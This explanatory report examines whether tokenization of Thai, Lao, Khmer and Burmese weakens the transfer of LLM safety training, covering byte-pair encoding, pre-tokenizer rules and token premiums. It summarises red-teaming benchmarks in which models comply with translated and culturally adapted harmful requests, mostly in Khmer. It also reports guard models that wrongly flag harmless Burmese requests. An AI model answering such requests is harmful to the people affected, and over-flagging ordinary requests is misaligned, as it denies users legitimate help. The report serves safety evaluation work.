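# Do tokenization disparities in scripts without word spaces weaken the transfer of safety training?

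## Scripts without word spaces, tokens and safety training

Before a large language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. A token can be as short as a single byte or as long as a whole word or more. The scripts of Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese have no spaces between words, and many tokenizers cut these languages into far more pieces than English. Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in Khmer, Lao or Burmese than in English, the language of most safety training. Researchers disagree about whether the splitting contributes to the weaker safety behaviour, since both problems tend to occur in languages with little text on the web.

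Khmer alone has about 21 million speakers, and a weak safeguard in Khmer affects anyone who asks an ordinary question in it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, cites a case from Hausa, a West African language, in which a model presented toxic local products as safe for people. The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the tokenizer is to blame, the developer has to replace it and retrain much of the model. If text is scarce, the developer has to find more of it, and if the safety training is too narrow, the developer has to broaden it.

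### How the four scripts work

All four scripts descend from Brahmi, an ancient Indian script, and are what linguists call abugidas. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes an abugida as a script in which each consonant letter carries a built-in vowel, and any other vowel appears as a mark attached to the consonant. In Lao, however, a consonant letter stands for the consonant sound alone, and writers spell out even the short a, according to the Unicode Consortium, which assigns each character its number in computer text.

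A vowel sign can appear above, below, before or after its consonant, or on both sides of it. Khmer and Burmese text stores the sign after the consonant, wherever it appears. Thai and Lao text stores left-hand vowels first, in the order they are typed. The Thai syllable เก (ke) is therefore stored as vowel, then consonant, and the Khmer word ទេ ("no") as consonant, then vowel, although both show the vowel on the left. Khmer also places the later consonants of a cluster under the first one. Each of these subscripts takes two stored characters, and the common word ខ្ញុំ ("I") takes five in total.

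Thai writers leave a space roughly where English has a comma or a full stop, Lao writers between phrases or sentences, and Khmer writers between clauses and between the parts of a name. Burmese writers put spaces between phrases, some of them only two or three syllables long. Readers find the words because they know them, but software has more difficulty. According to W3C's *Thai Layout Requirements* (2024), a draft guide from the body that sets web standards, even Thai syllable boundaries are difficult to detect by algorithm, because the same ordinary consonant letters both open and close syllables. Writers can mark word breaks with an invisible Unicode character, the zero width space, for purposes such as line layout. Chinese and Japanese also do without word spaces, so the term "unsegmented script" covers them too.

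Computers usually store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, in an encoding called UTF-8. In Yergeau's UTF-8 standard, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, and every character numbered from U+0800 to U+FFFF takes three. That range includes all the basic letters and signs of Thai, Lao, Burmese and Khmer. Even before tokenization, the Khmer word for "I" therefore takes 15 bytes, while the English word takes one.

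### From bytes to a vocabulary

Many tokenizers, including those of the GPT and Llama models, use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which derives from a 1994 method for compressing files. Training starts with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, so the tokenizer can represent any text in any script. The training program counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a large collection of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, replaces the pair throughout the collection, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen by the developer, commonly 100,000 tokens or more. To split a new text into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

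The Khmer word ភាសា ("language") has four characters: the consonant ភ, the vowel sign ា, the consonant ស and the same vowel sign again. In UTF-8 these become 12 bytes, written in hexadecimal as E1 9E 97, E1 9E B6, E1 9E 9F and E1 9E B6. The table shows one way the learning could proceed.

| Merge learned | Pieces of the word afterwards | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | E1 · 9E · 97 · E1 · 9E · B6 · E1 · 9E · 9F · E1 · 9E · B6 | 12 |
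| E1 with 9E | E1 9E · 97 · E1 9E · B6 · E1 9E · 9F · E1 9E · B6 | 8 |
| E1 9E with B6, giving ◌ា | E1 9E · 97 · ◌ា · E1 9E · 9F · ◌ា | 6 |
| E1 9E with 97, giving ភ | ភ · ◌ា · E1 9E · 9F · ◌ា | 5 |
| E1 9E with 9F, giving ស | ភ · ◌ា · ស · ◌ា | 4 |
| ស with ◌ា | ភ · ◌ា · សា | 3 |
| ភ with ◌ា | ភា · សា | 2 |
| ភា with សា | ភាសា | 1 |

The top row shows what *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes as byte fallback, with three tokens for every character. The tokenizer can learn the first merge from only a little Khmer text, because every Khmer consonant and many of the vowel signs begin with the bytes E1 9E. Each later merge requires more text. The tokenizer learns the last one only if the training text contains this particular word, or longer words built on it, often enough for the merge to be added to the vocabulary ahead of other candidates.

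Most of those competitors are English. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, sampled a million sentences in eleven languages to train tokenizers, keeping the proportions of a large multilingual web collection. The sample held 604,793 English sentences, 115,159 Thai, 1,349 Burmese, 1,253 Khmer and 236 Lao. At those proportions, a Khmer pair must appear nearly 500 times as often per sentence as an English pair to be merged equally early. Thai, with about a fifth as many sentences as English, is in a much better position than the other three. The same shortage leaves a model with little Khmer or Lao text to learn from, which is why the effects of tokenization and of scarce text are so hard to separate.

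The pre-tokenizer also limits merges. It divides the text into chunks before any merging, and no token can cross the border between two chunks. In English the chunks are mostly words, so the tokenizer cannot build a single token for "the cat". *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) notes that in an unsegmented script, with no spaces to cut at, chunks would run as long as a whole sentence. Its tokenizer cuts Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese text every six letters, counting each letter together with its marks. Many older pre-tokenizers cut at the vowel signs instead, which sets a minimum token count that more training text cannot lower.

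### Counting tokens

The usual measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts a language is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word, so 13 tokens for ten words is a fertility of 1.3. In practice, researchers count the stretches of text between spaces as words, which works for English or Hindi. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that these stretches average 5.1 syllables in Burmese. A tokenizer that gave every syllable exactly one token would therefore have a fertility of 5.1 and seem very inefficient, mostly because Burmese writers leave spaces less often.

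Regmi and colleagues leave fertility (tokens per word) undefined for Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese and count tokens per 100 characters instead. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines fertility per space-delimited word and applies it to 38 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Its fertility values for these three therefore reflect both how finely the tokenizer splits the text and how far apart the spaces are. This matters because the study contains the most direct argument that tokenization weakens safety. A third option is to run a word-segmentation program first and count the words it finds, but the result then depends on how that program divides the text.

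Token premium avoids words altogether. It compares the same content in two languages:

$$\text{token premium of language } L = \frac{\text{tokens for a text in } L}{\text{tokens for the same text in English}}$$

Lee and colleagues call the premium "tokenizer parity" and calculate it from the average number of tokens per sentence in each language, using 1,012 sentences translated into all of them. A premium of 3 means that a user charged by the token pays three times the English price for the same request, and that the model's fixed input length holds a third as much content. A higher premium doesn't necessarily mean that a tokenizer splits a language such as Khmer into more pieces, because the premium also depends on the English count. When Lee and colleagues enlarged one tokenizer's vocabulary, the token counts of the Southeast Asian languages fell, but the English count fell further, so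 the average premium rose.

### Where the cuts fall

Neither measure captures where the boundaries between tokens fall. For example, a tokenizer can split ភាសា into its four characters. It can also split the word into ភ, the first vowel sign joined to the first two bytes of ស, the remaining byte of ស, and the last vowel sign. Both splits produce four tokens, but in the second, no token contains all of the consonant ស.

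*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) reports such merges in tokenizers for single languages, each with a vocabulary of 64,000. In one for Thai, 42,831 tokens mixed whole characters with parts of characters. A handful of early merges caused this by joining common Thai characters to the two bytes that usually begin the next character, and each of these merges led to many more. Forbidding merges that break a character removed these tokens and, in nearly every language tested, also lowered token counts. A tokenizer with good token borders can therefore also have low token counts, but it doesn't always.

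The tokenizer of mBERT, an early multilingual model, looked for words between spaces. *What are the limits of cross-lingual dense passage retrieval for low-resource languages?* (2024) gives an example in which it turned each unspaced stretch of a Khmer sentence into a single "unknown" token. This is an extreme case of a low token count being no benefit, because the model received none of the sentence's content.

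Tokens that contain whole characters but cross word boundaries fall between these extremes. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* describes adding new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen3, two openly available model families. With a pre-tokenizer that keeps vowel signs attached to their letters, 28% of the new Thai tokens for Llama 3 and 25% for Qwen3 covered more than one dictionary word, compared with 33% and 31% under the old rule, which cuts at the signs. Keeping the signs attached also lengthened the new Burmese tokens from an average of 1.3 syllables to 2.2 for Llama 3 and 1.8 for Qwen3.

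Tokens that span two words are not a fault in themselves, and some designers build them on purpose, but in an unsegmented script they can make the pieces of a word change with its neighbours. In ភាសាខ្មែរ ("Khmer language"), the last vowel sign of the first word may fuse with the opening bytes of the second, which leaves "language" in a form that may not appear in the model's other training sentences. An English word after a space is far better protected from such changes. If tokenization does weaken safety behaviour, the cause could be the number of pieces or this instability, and an experiment that reduces the number does not necessarily remove the instability.

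### Safety training and transfer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model will continue a request for a bomb recipe much as it continues any other text. Safety training is the later fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and follow instructions. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes the two usual parts of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate suitable answers, including refusals, from a curated set of harmful and harmless examples. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict people's choices and uses its scores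 as the reward.

Both parts need many annotated examples, benchmarks to check the result, and people to give feedback. Developers have these mainly for English and a few other large languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out, and for many languages nobody has collected them. Some researchers now generate the examples by machine. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a template method that spans 60 languages and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything in Khmer would be useless but would still pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

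For most languages, then, developers rely on transfer, meaning that behaviour a model learns in one language carries over to others without separate training. A model trained on refusals only in English may still refuse a request in Khmer if its internal representation of the request is close enough to that of the English equivalent. In practice, transfer is partial. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal training in English alone does not secure other languages even against the same categories of harm, and that transfer works better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Thai and Lao are closely related, but none of the four languages is closely related to English.

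Researchers have proposed three explanations for the weak transfer. Shah and colleagues propose that splitting words into many tokens leaves safety concepts loosely bound across the fragments, so the refusals learned in training fail to trigger. Several studies reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the weak transfer mainly to pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in the language to build the representations that safety training depends on. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, suggests that models represent the harmful concept in such languages but fail to connect it to the mechanism that produces a refusal.

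## How many tokens Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese take

A Khmer news text takes about two and a half times as many tokens as its English original with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, and more than fourteen times as many with Mistral's. High counts come partly from pre-tokenizers that split text at vowel signs and partly from tokenizers that learned too few merges for the language. The distinction between these causes matters for safety because a splitting rule can raise the token count even for a language the model knows well.

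### The vowel-sign rule

The rule goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its pre-tokenizer treats an unbroken run of letters as one chunk. This works well for English, whose vowels are letters. But Unicode classes most vowel signs in Khmer and Burmese, and many in Thai and Lao, as combining marks, so each mark ends the run of letters and starts a new chunk.

Regmi and colleagues prove that a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks:

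$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

Here *s* is any text, *P(s)* is its list of chunks and *T(s)* is its list of tokens. Every chunk starts with at least one token, and each merge replaces two tokens in the same chunk with one, so every chunk keeps at least one token. This is true for any vocabulary size and any training text, so adding Khmer text can't reduce the number of tokens below the number of chunks.

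GPT-2's rule cuts ភាសា ("language") into four chunks, ភ · ◌ា · ស · ◌ា. The tokenizer can still learn the four merges in the earlier table that assemble single characters, but it can't learn the other three, which join characters together, so the word stays at four tokens however often it occurs.

Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a milder version of GPT-2's rule, which lets one character that is not a letter attach to the front of the letters after it. In Khmer that character is often a vowel sign. The word ភាសា ("language") is split into ភ · ◌ាស · ◌ា, so it takes at least three tokens. In the longer phrase ភាសាខ្មែរ ("Khmer language"), GPT-2's rule gives nine chunks and the milder rule gives five: ភ · ◌ាស · ◌ាខ · ◌្ម · ◌ែរ. The third chunk joins the last vowel of "language" to the first consonant of "Khmer". The milder rule saves tokens, but it attaches vowels to the wrong consonants, and no token can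 contain the whole word for "language". A repaired rule, which counts combining marks as part of a word, leaves the phrase as one chunk.

Regmi and colleagues counted chunks under GPT-2's rule and under the repaired one, using the same sentences translated into 26 languages.

| Language | Chunks per 100 characters, GPT-2's rule | Chunks per 100 characters, repaired rule | Increase caused by GPT-2's rule |
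|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 37.4 | 4.1 | 9.02 times |
| Burmese | 63.9 | 8.4 | 7.58 times |
| Lao | 39.7 | 6.7 | 5.95 times |
| Khmer | 73.6 | 14.4 | 5.11 times |

The first column gives the limit that matters, and Thai has the lowest figure of the four there, about half of Khmer's. Thai has the largest increase in the last column because its chunks under the repaired rule run to the next space or punctuation mark, about 24 characters on average. No realistic tokenizer would have a single token for each such stretch, so the low starting point has little practical meaning and the size of the increase is misleading.

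According to *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, combining marks make up 21% of the characters in Thai text and 50% in Burmese. Thai has a smaller share because Unicode classes several of its most common vowels, including า and เ, as letters rather than combining marks.

A minimum is of little use unless real tokenizers come near it. Regmi and colleagues tested this by training pairs of tokenizers that differed only in the rule, for Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Tamil and Malayalam. Every tokenizer with the old rule ended within 2.2% of its minimum. When they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, Nepali fertility changed by 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under the repaired one. None of the trained tokenizers covered Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese, and the five pairs were trained on text that was half in the target language, a far larger share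 than any of these four languages has in a general-purpose tokenizer's training text. For these languages, the study establishes the minimum but not how close a tokenizer gets to it.

*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* reports that two published Burmese extensions of existing vocabularies, for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, used 1.3% and 3.6% more tokens, respectively, than the minimum their pre-tokenizers allow. The pre-tokenizer's rule therefore does limit a tokenizer that has many Burmese merges. For Thai, an expanded vocabulary for the model LFM2 still used 82% more tokens than its minimum, so better merges could have reduced the count considerably before the rule became the limit.

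The letters-only rule is common. Regmi and colleagues examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the 1,345 text-generation models they could classify, 63.3% had the rule, and those models accounted for 72.5% of the group's downloads. Many of the models are adapted from the same few base models, but the rule also appeared in 52.9% of the 412 distinct tokenizers. The census counts models with the rule even if people use them only in English, where it does no harm, and it leaves out models whose files require permission to download. The tokenizers of several newer models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5, no longer use the rule.

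### Burmese and Thai after repair

The same vocabulary-extension paper measured how many tokens a repair saves. It compared three versions of each tokenizer on 1,012 translated sentences: the original, one with up to 32,000 new merges learned from web text in the target language under the old rule, and one with new merges learned under the repaired rule. The figures are token premiums.

| Language and tokenizer | Original | New merges, old rule | New merges, repaired rule |
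|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese, Llama 3 | 11.62 | 3.02 | 1.21 |
| Burmese, Qwen3 | 8.93 | 2.99 | 1.11 |
| Thai, Llama 3 | 2.19 | 1.49 | 0.95 |
| Thai, Qwen3 | 2.55 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

English token counts are the same in all three versions, so the whole change comes from Burmese or Thai. Llama 3's original figure for Burmese is close to the 11.7 that Lee and colleagues cite from a 2023 measurement of GPT-4's tokenizer.

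For Burmese on Llama 3, new merges alone cut the token count almost fourfold, and repairing the rule then cut it by a further factor of 2.5. Most of the original excess therefore came from missing merges. Only after that did the rule become the main obstacle, because the training program ran out of pairs it was allowed to join and stopped short of 32,000. Repairing the rule without adding merges has almost no effect. In the paper's test on Nepali, it changed Llama 3's premium only from 2.58 to 2.61, because the old merges still split the words in the same places.

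The repaired Thai figures are below 1, meaning that Thai takes fewer tokens than English. The absence of word spaces therefore doesn't force a high count, and may even lower it slightly, since some of the new tokens cover more than one word. However, these results came from giving one language 32,000 entries, a quarter the size of Llama 3's original vocabulary. A developer supporting a hundred languages could not give each of them that many.

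### Khmer in current tokenizers

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compares current tokenizers on 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, also includes token counts for Khmer and Thai. The table shows Serval's token premiums, the M-GATE ratios, and whether each pre-tokenizer splits text at vowel signs.

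| Tokenizer | Cuts at vowel signs | Khmer premium | Khmer, M-GATE ratio | Thai, M-GATE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 3 | no | 2.43 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, o200k | no | 3.24 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | yes | 6.27 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek, V3 and V4 | no | 6.46 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | yes | 8.50 | – | – |
| Mistral, Tekken | no | 14.32 | 13.1 | 2.7 |

The M-GATE ratios and the premiums measure slightly different things. Serval describes the M-GATE ratios as per-character, meaning they compare tokens per character in each language with tokens per character in English. The difference is large for Chinese, because one Chinese character carries far more meaning than one English letter. The Chinese ratio with Google's tokenizer is 3.2, while the premium with Gemma 3 is only 1.09. For Khmer, the M-GATE figures are just 7% to 10% lower than the premiums, so the choice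 of measure matters little.

M-GATE also covers tokenizers that Serval did not test on Khmer. The ratio is 2.6 for Llama 4, 5.0 for Grok 4, 5.9 for the Chinese model Kimi and 8.5 for MiniMax M3. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 has the same ratio as Mistral, 13.1. Burkert and colleagues found identical figures for these two tokenizers in every language they tested, and suspect a common origin.

The vowel-sign rule does not explain this ranking. DeepSeek's tokenizer keeps vowel signs attached but still needs slightly more tokens for Khmer than Qwen3's, which splits text at them. Mistral's also keeps them attached and has the highest count. In M-GATE, Mistral's tokenizer averages 4.6 English characters per token, so a ratio of 13.1 works out at about 2.8 tokens for each Khmer character, which has only three bytes. Nearly every byte is therefore a separate token, and the tokenizer apparently lacks even the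 merge of E1 with 9E, the first and easiest in the earlier table. A better pre-tokenizer does not help when the tokenizer has almost no merges for a language.

A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee those merges either. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers on the same two megabytes of text per language and found that how a developer allocates the vocabulary matters more than its size. Gubler also found that modern tokenizers improved on GPT-2's by a factor of 5.7 on Khmer, while on English the difference was less than 1.1 times.

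Developers who adapt a model to a new region inherit its tokenizer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models for Southeast Asian languages that build on Nemotron 3. The developers kept Nemotron 3's tokenizer to avoid disturbing the trained layers that depend on it. This tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. The developers trained the model further on a corpus of 150 billion tokens, but they write that additional language data can't fully compensate for inefficient tokenization.

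Lao is the hardest of the four to assess. M-GATE includes neither Lao nor Burmese. Serval groups Lao with Khmer, Tibetan and Dhivehi (the language of the Maldives) and reports that premiums for the group reach 10 to 14 on the least suitable tokenizers, but it gives no separate figure for Lao.

### How scarce text raises the count

The commercial tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, training text and pre-tokenizer all at once, and most of their developers do not disclose their training text. Lee and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by training several kinds of tokenizer on the same million sentences, only 236 of them Lao.

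With a vocabulary of about 90,000, ordinary byte-pair encoding gave an average premium of 2.18 across Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, and 1.30 across Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. The 2.18 average is far below Llama 3's premium of 11.62 for Burmese, but these tokenizers covered only eleven languages, and the average includes Thai, which has far more text in the sample than Burmese.

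Three other methods produced very different results from the same sample:

- Parity-aware byte-pair encoding chooses each merge to help whichever language the tokenizer currently compresses worst. Its average premium for the five languages was 1.22.
- MYTE gives short codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, and had an average of 1.32.
- The Byte Latent Transformer has no fixed vocabulary. A small model groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are. Its average was 3.38, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small model having seen too little text in these scripts.

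Scarce text raises the token count when the method assigns vocabulary by frequency, as ordinary byte-pair encoding does. A developer who measures and corrects the imbalance can bring the premium close to 1 with the same 236 Lao sentences. But parity-aware encoding needs a separate set of sentences translated into all the languages, and it split the language models' full training corpus into 82 billion tokens instead of 72 billion. MYTE split the same corpus into 269 billion. Its premium is low mainly because it also splits English into small pieces, so a low premium alone doesn't show that a model receives Lao in large, meaningful pieces.

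If a model uses ordinary byte-pair encoding, a researcher who finds that safety falls as the token count rises may be measuring the effect of scarce training text rather than of tokenization.

### Which tokenizers outsiders can inspect

OpenAI publishes o200k, the tokenizer shared by GPT-4o, the GPT-5 family and the open gpt-oss models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral publish theirs with their open models. Google publishes Gemma 3's tokenizer, and Serval notes that Gemini 2.0 uses the same one. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Gemini as a service and Anthropic's Claude give outsiders only a token count for the text they submit. The count doesn't show where a Khmer sentence is divided, so outsiders cannot check whether the tokens split characters or run across words.

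Claude's Khmer and Thai token ratios relative to English have fallen because its newer tokenizer splits English into more tokens. In M-GATE, the Khmer ratio falls from 4.7 for Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 3.5 for Claude 4.7 and 4.8, and the Thai ratio falls from 3.9 to 2.9. Over the same versions, the average English token shrinks from 4.2 characters to 3.1. Dividing each ratio by the average English token length for that generation gives about 1.1 tokens per Khmer character and 0.9 per Thai character in both generations, so Khmer and Thai text still takes about as many tokens as before.

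Serval found that the tokenizer shared by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 also splits text into small pieces. It used 84,000 tokens for an English text that took other tokenizers 52,000 to 54,000. Besides English, Serval tested only French and Chinese, so there is no comparable figure for Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese.

### An instruction of 1,000 tokens

With Llama 3's original tokenizer, an instruction that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes about 11,620 in Burmese and 2,190 in Thai. With the repaired tokenizer, the Burmese version would take about 1,210. At the original rate, a model that accepts 128,000 tokens at a time can hold only as much Burmese text as would take about 11,000 tokens in English. Longer inputs also require more computation. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length,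 and the Burmese version needs about 135 times as many as the English. Total computation rises by a smaller factor because, as Serval points out, these comparisons are only part of the model's work.

Many developers leave the instruction in English when the user writes in Burmese, so the instruction makes up a smaller share of the conversation's tokens. If the instruction and the user's message would each take 1,000 tokens in English, the instruction is half of an English conversation but only about 8% of the Burmese one. Token counts can't show whether this makes the model follow the instruction less closely.

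These problems are much milder for Thai. Gemma 3 needs only 0.37 tokens per Thai character in Gubler's test. The highest Thai ratio in M-GATE is 4.5, for MiniMax M3, about half that model's ratio for Khmer. Tokenizers are trained on far more Thai text than Burmese, and Thai has fewer marks where a pre-tokenizer splits the text. Both languages are written without word spaces, so a safety study that grouped them together would combine a premium of 2 with one of 11. The choice of model matters as much, since Gemma 3 encodes the same Khmer request in about a sixth as many tokens as a Mistral model.

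## What safety tests find in these languages

In the main comparison that includes Khmer, three small open models give harmful answers much more often in Khmer than in Korean or Japanese, while a fourth does not. Guard models, the separate classifiers that label requests or answers as safe or harmful, lose some accuracy in Thai and usually far more in Burmese. None of these tests include Lao. An explanation of weak transfer has to account for differences between models as well as between languages, and some of these differences come from how researchers test.

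### Harmful requests in Thai and Khmer

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, tested four open models in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They started from harmful English requests in existing test sets and kept only those that six large models all assigned to the same category of harm. From these they made 500 matched pairs for each language, each with a direct translation and a culturally adapted version. The adapted version has the same harmful aim but a local setting drawn from the country's news reports, laws and online communities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and experts in each language and culture reviewed the adapted ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

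The table shows the success rate, the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. The first figure is for translated requests and the second for adapted ones.

| Model | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 / 51.8 | 37.6 / 44.7 | 38.5 / 49.3 | 59.8 / 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 / 30.6 | 17.8 / 23.0 | 24.4 / 33.5 | 62.7 / 69.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 25.4 / 35.8 | 35.4 / 46.4 | 58.9 / 68.2 | 68.2 / 70.8 |
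| Gemma 3 12B | 19.6 / 34.4 | 12.8 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 40.2 | 15.6 / 34.2 |
| Average | 29.1 / 38.2 | 25.9 / 33.8 | 36.0 / 47.8 | 51.6 / 60.1 |

Japanese also has no spaces between words, yet it has the lowest average, below Korean, which does have spaces. An unsegmented script is therefore not an obstacle to safety training by itself. Khmer has far less text on the web than Japanese and a much higher token count, and comparing these four languages can't separate the effects of these two differences.

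Thai falls between the extremes, but its position depends on the model. Qwen2.5 responds to translated Thai requests about as safely as to Korean ones. EXAONE, LG's Korean and English model, gives harmful answers to 58.9% of them, even though Thai has plenty of web text.

Gemma 3 is the exception in Khmer. Its success rate there is lower than in Korean or Thai, and about a quarter of Llama 3.1's. Its tokenizer also has the lowest Khmer token premium in Serval's comparison, as one would expect if heavy splitting weakened safety. But Gemma 3 is the largest of the four models, and it comes from a different developer with its own training text and safety training. One exception among four models is weak evidence for any of these causes.

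Choi and colleagues did not test English, so their figures allow comparison among the four languages but don't measure how much safety is lost in transfer from English. They also used only harmful requests, so the study doesn't measure how often models wrongly refuse harmless ones. Gemma 3's low Khmer figure could partly reflect excessive refusal in Khmer, although the model evidently doesn't refuse everything, since adapted requests more than double that figure to 34.2%.

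In *ThaiSafetyBench*, a larger test devoted to Thai, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) put 1,954 harmful requests to 24 models. Nearly half the requests were translated from an English test set and corrected by Thai speakers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged every answer, and the attack success rate is the average of their verdicts. Commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were generally safer than open ones, though SeaLLMs v3 7B, an open model for Southeast Asian languages, came close.

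Within a model family, the larger model gave fewer harmful answers. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so token counts can't explain that difference. Ukarapol and colleagues also compared general models with versions trained further on Thai or other regional text. The extra training had no consistent effect on safety, and they suspect the result depends on whether the new data includes safety examples. This is weak evidence against the idea that more text is enough, but further training can also weaken refusals that a model had already learned.

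ThaiSafetyBench, too, contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure excessive refusal, as Ukarapol and colleagues acknowledge.

### Guard models in Thai and Burmese

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese. Its general part has the same 600 requests in each language, 349 harmful and 251 harmless, drawn in equal numbers from three English test sets. Google's translation software produced a first version, and bilingual annotators then edited every text. Unlike the Thai and Khmer tests above, this one measures false alarms.

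Tasawong and colleagues publish each guard's false-alarm rate and its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The number of harmful requests caught follows from these two figures:

$$\text{caught} = \frac{F_1 \times (\text{false alarms} + 349)}{2 - F_1}$$

Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, has an F1 score of 0.692 in Burmese and raises 27 false alarms, which implies that it catches about 199 of the 349 harmful requests, or 57%. The table shows the results of this calculation for six systems, with the percentage of harmful requests caught first and the percentage of harmless requests wrongly flagged second.

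| System | English | Thai | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79 / 12 | 71 / 12 | 57 / 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70 / 9 | 66 / 11 | 65 / 36 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54 / 5 | 36 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 / 25 | 72 / 21 | 37 / 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 / 38 | 93 / 33 | 83 / 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 / 44 | 97 / 51 | 97 / 71 |

The first three are purpose-built guards. The last three are ordinary chat models that the researchers instructed to classify requests.

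OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 600 Burmese requests. Lowering its threshold for flagging would not help much. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, was 58.3 out of 100. Ranking the requests at random would give about 58.2, the percentage that are harmful.

Gemma 3 27B fails in the opposite way. It flags 97% of harmful requests in all three languages, but in Burmese it also flags 71% of harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would show no difference between its performance in English and Burmese.

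The two Llama 3.1 models are the most informative pair here because they share a tokenizer, so both receive every Burmese request as the same tokens. The 8B model catches 37% of the harmful Burmese requests and the 70B model catches 83%. The 70B model also wrongly flags more harmless requests, but it does so in English too. The gap between the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged is more than 35 points smaller in Burmese than in English for the 8B model, but only about 7 points smaller for the 70B model.

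Even splitting as heavy as Llama 3's therefore doesn't stop a large model from recognising harm in Burmese, though it could still hinder small models more. In *BURMESE-SAN*, Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) tested many models on seven ordinary Burmese tasks, such as answering questions and summarising, and found that size alone mattered less than a model's design, its representation of the language and its instruction tuning. A model that correctly labels a Burmese request as harmful may also still answer it.

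### Judges that misread the answers

Most researchers use another model to judge the answers in a safety test. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, checked how reliable such judges are. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated requests. A judge model marked the answers, and people who knew each language marked them too.

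People and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The exercise included none of the four languages of mainland Southeast Asia. Japanese has the highest figure, so a large amount of training text evidently doesn't make a judge reliable. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning, which makes models look safer than they are.

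Indirect refusals can also mislead a judge that looks for explicit ones. The annotators noticed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid a flat refusal, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes declined by describing a legal alternative or advising the user against the plan. The judge would count such answers as compliance, which would lower the measured refusal rate even though the model gave no harmful help.

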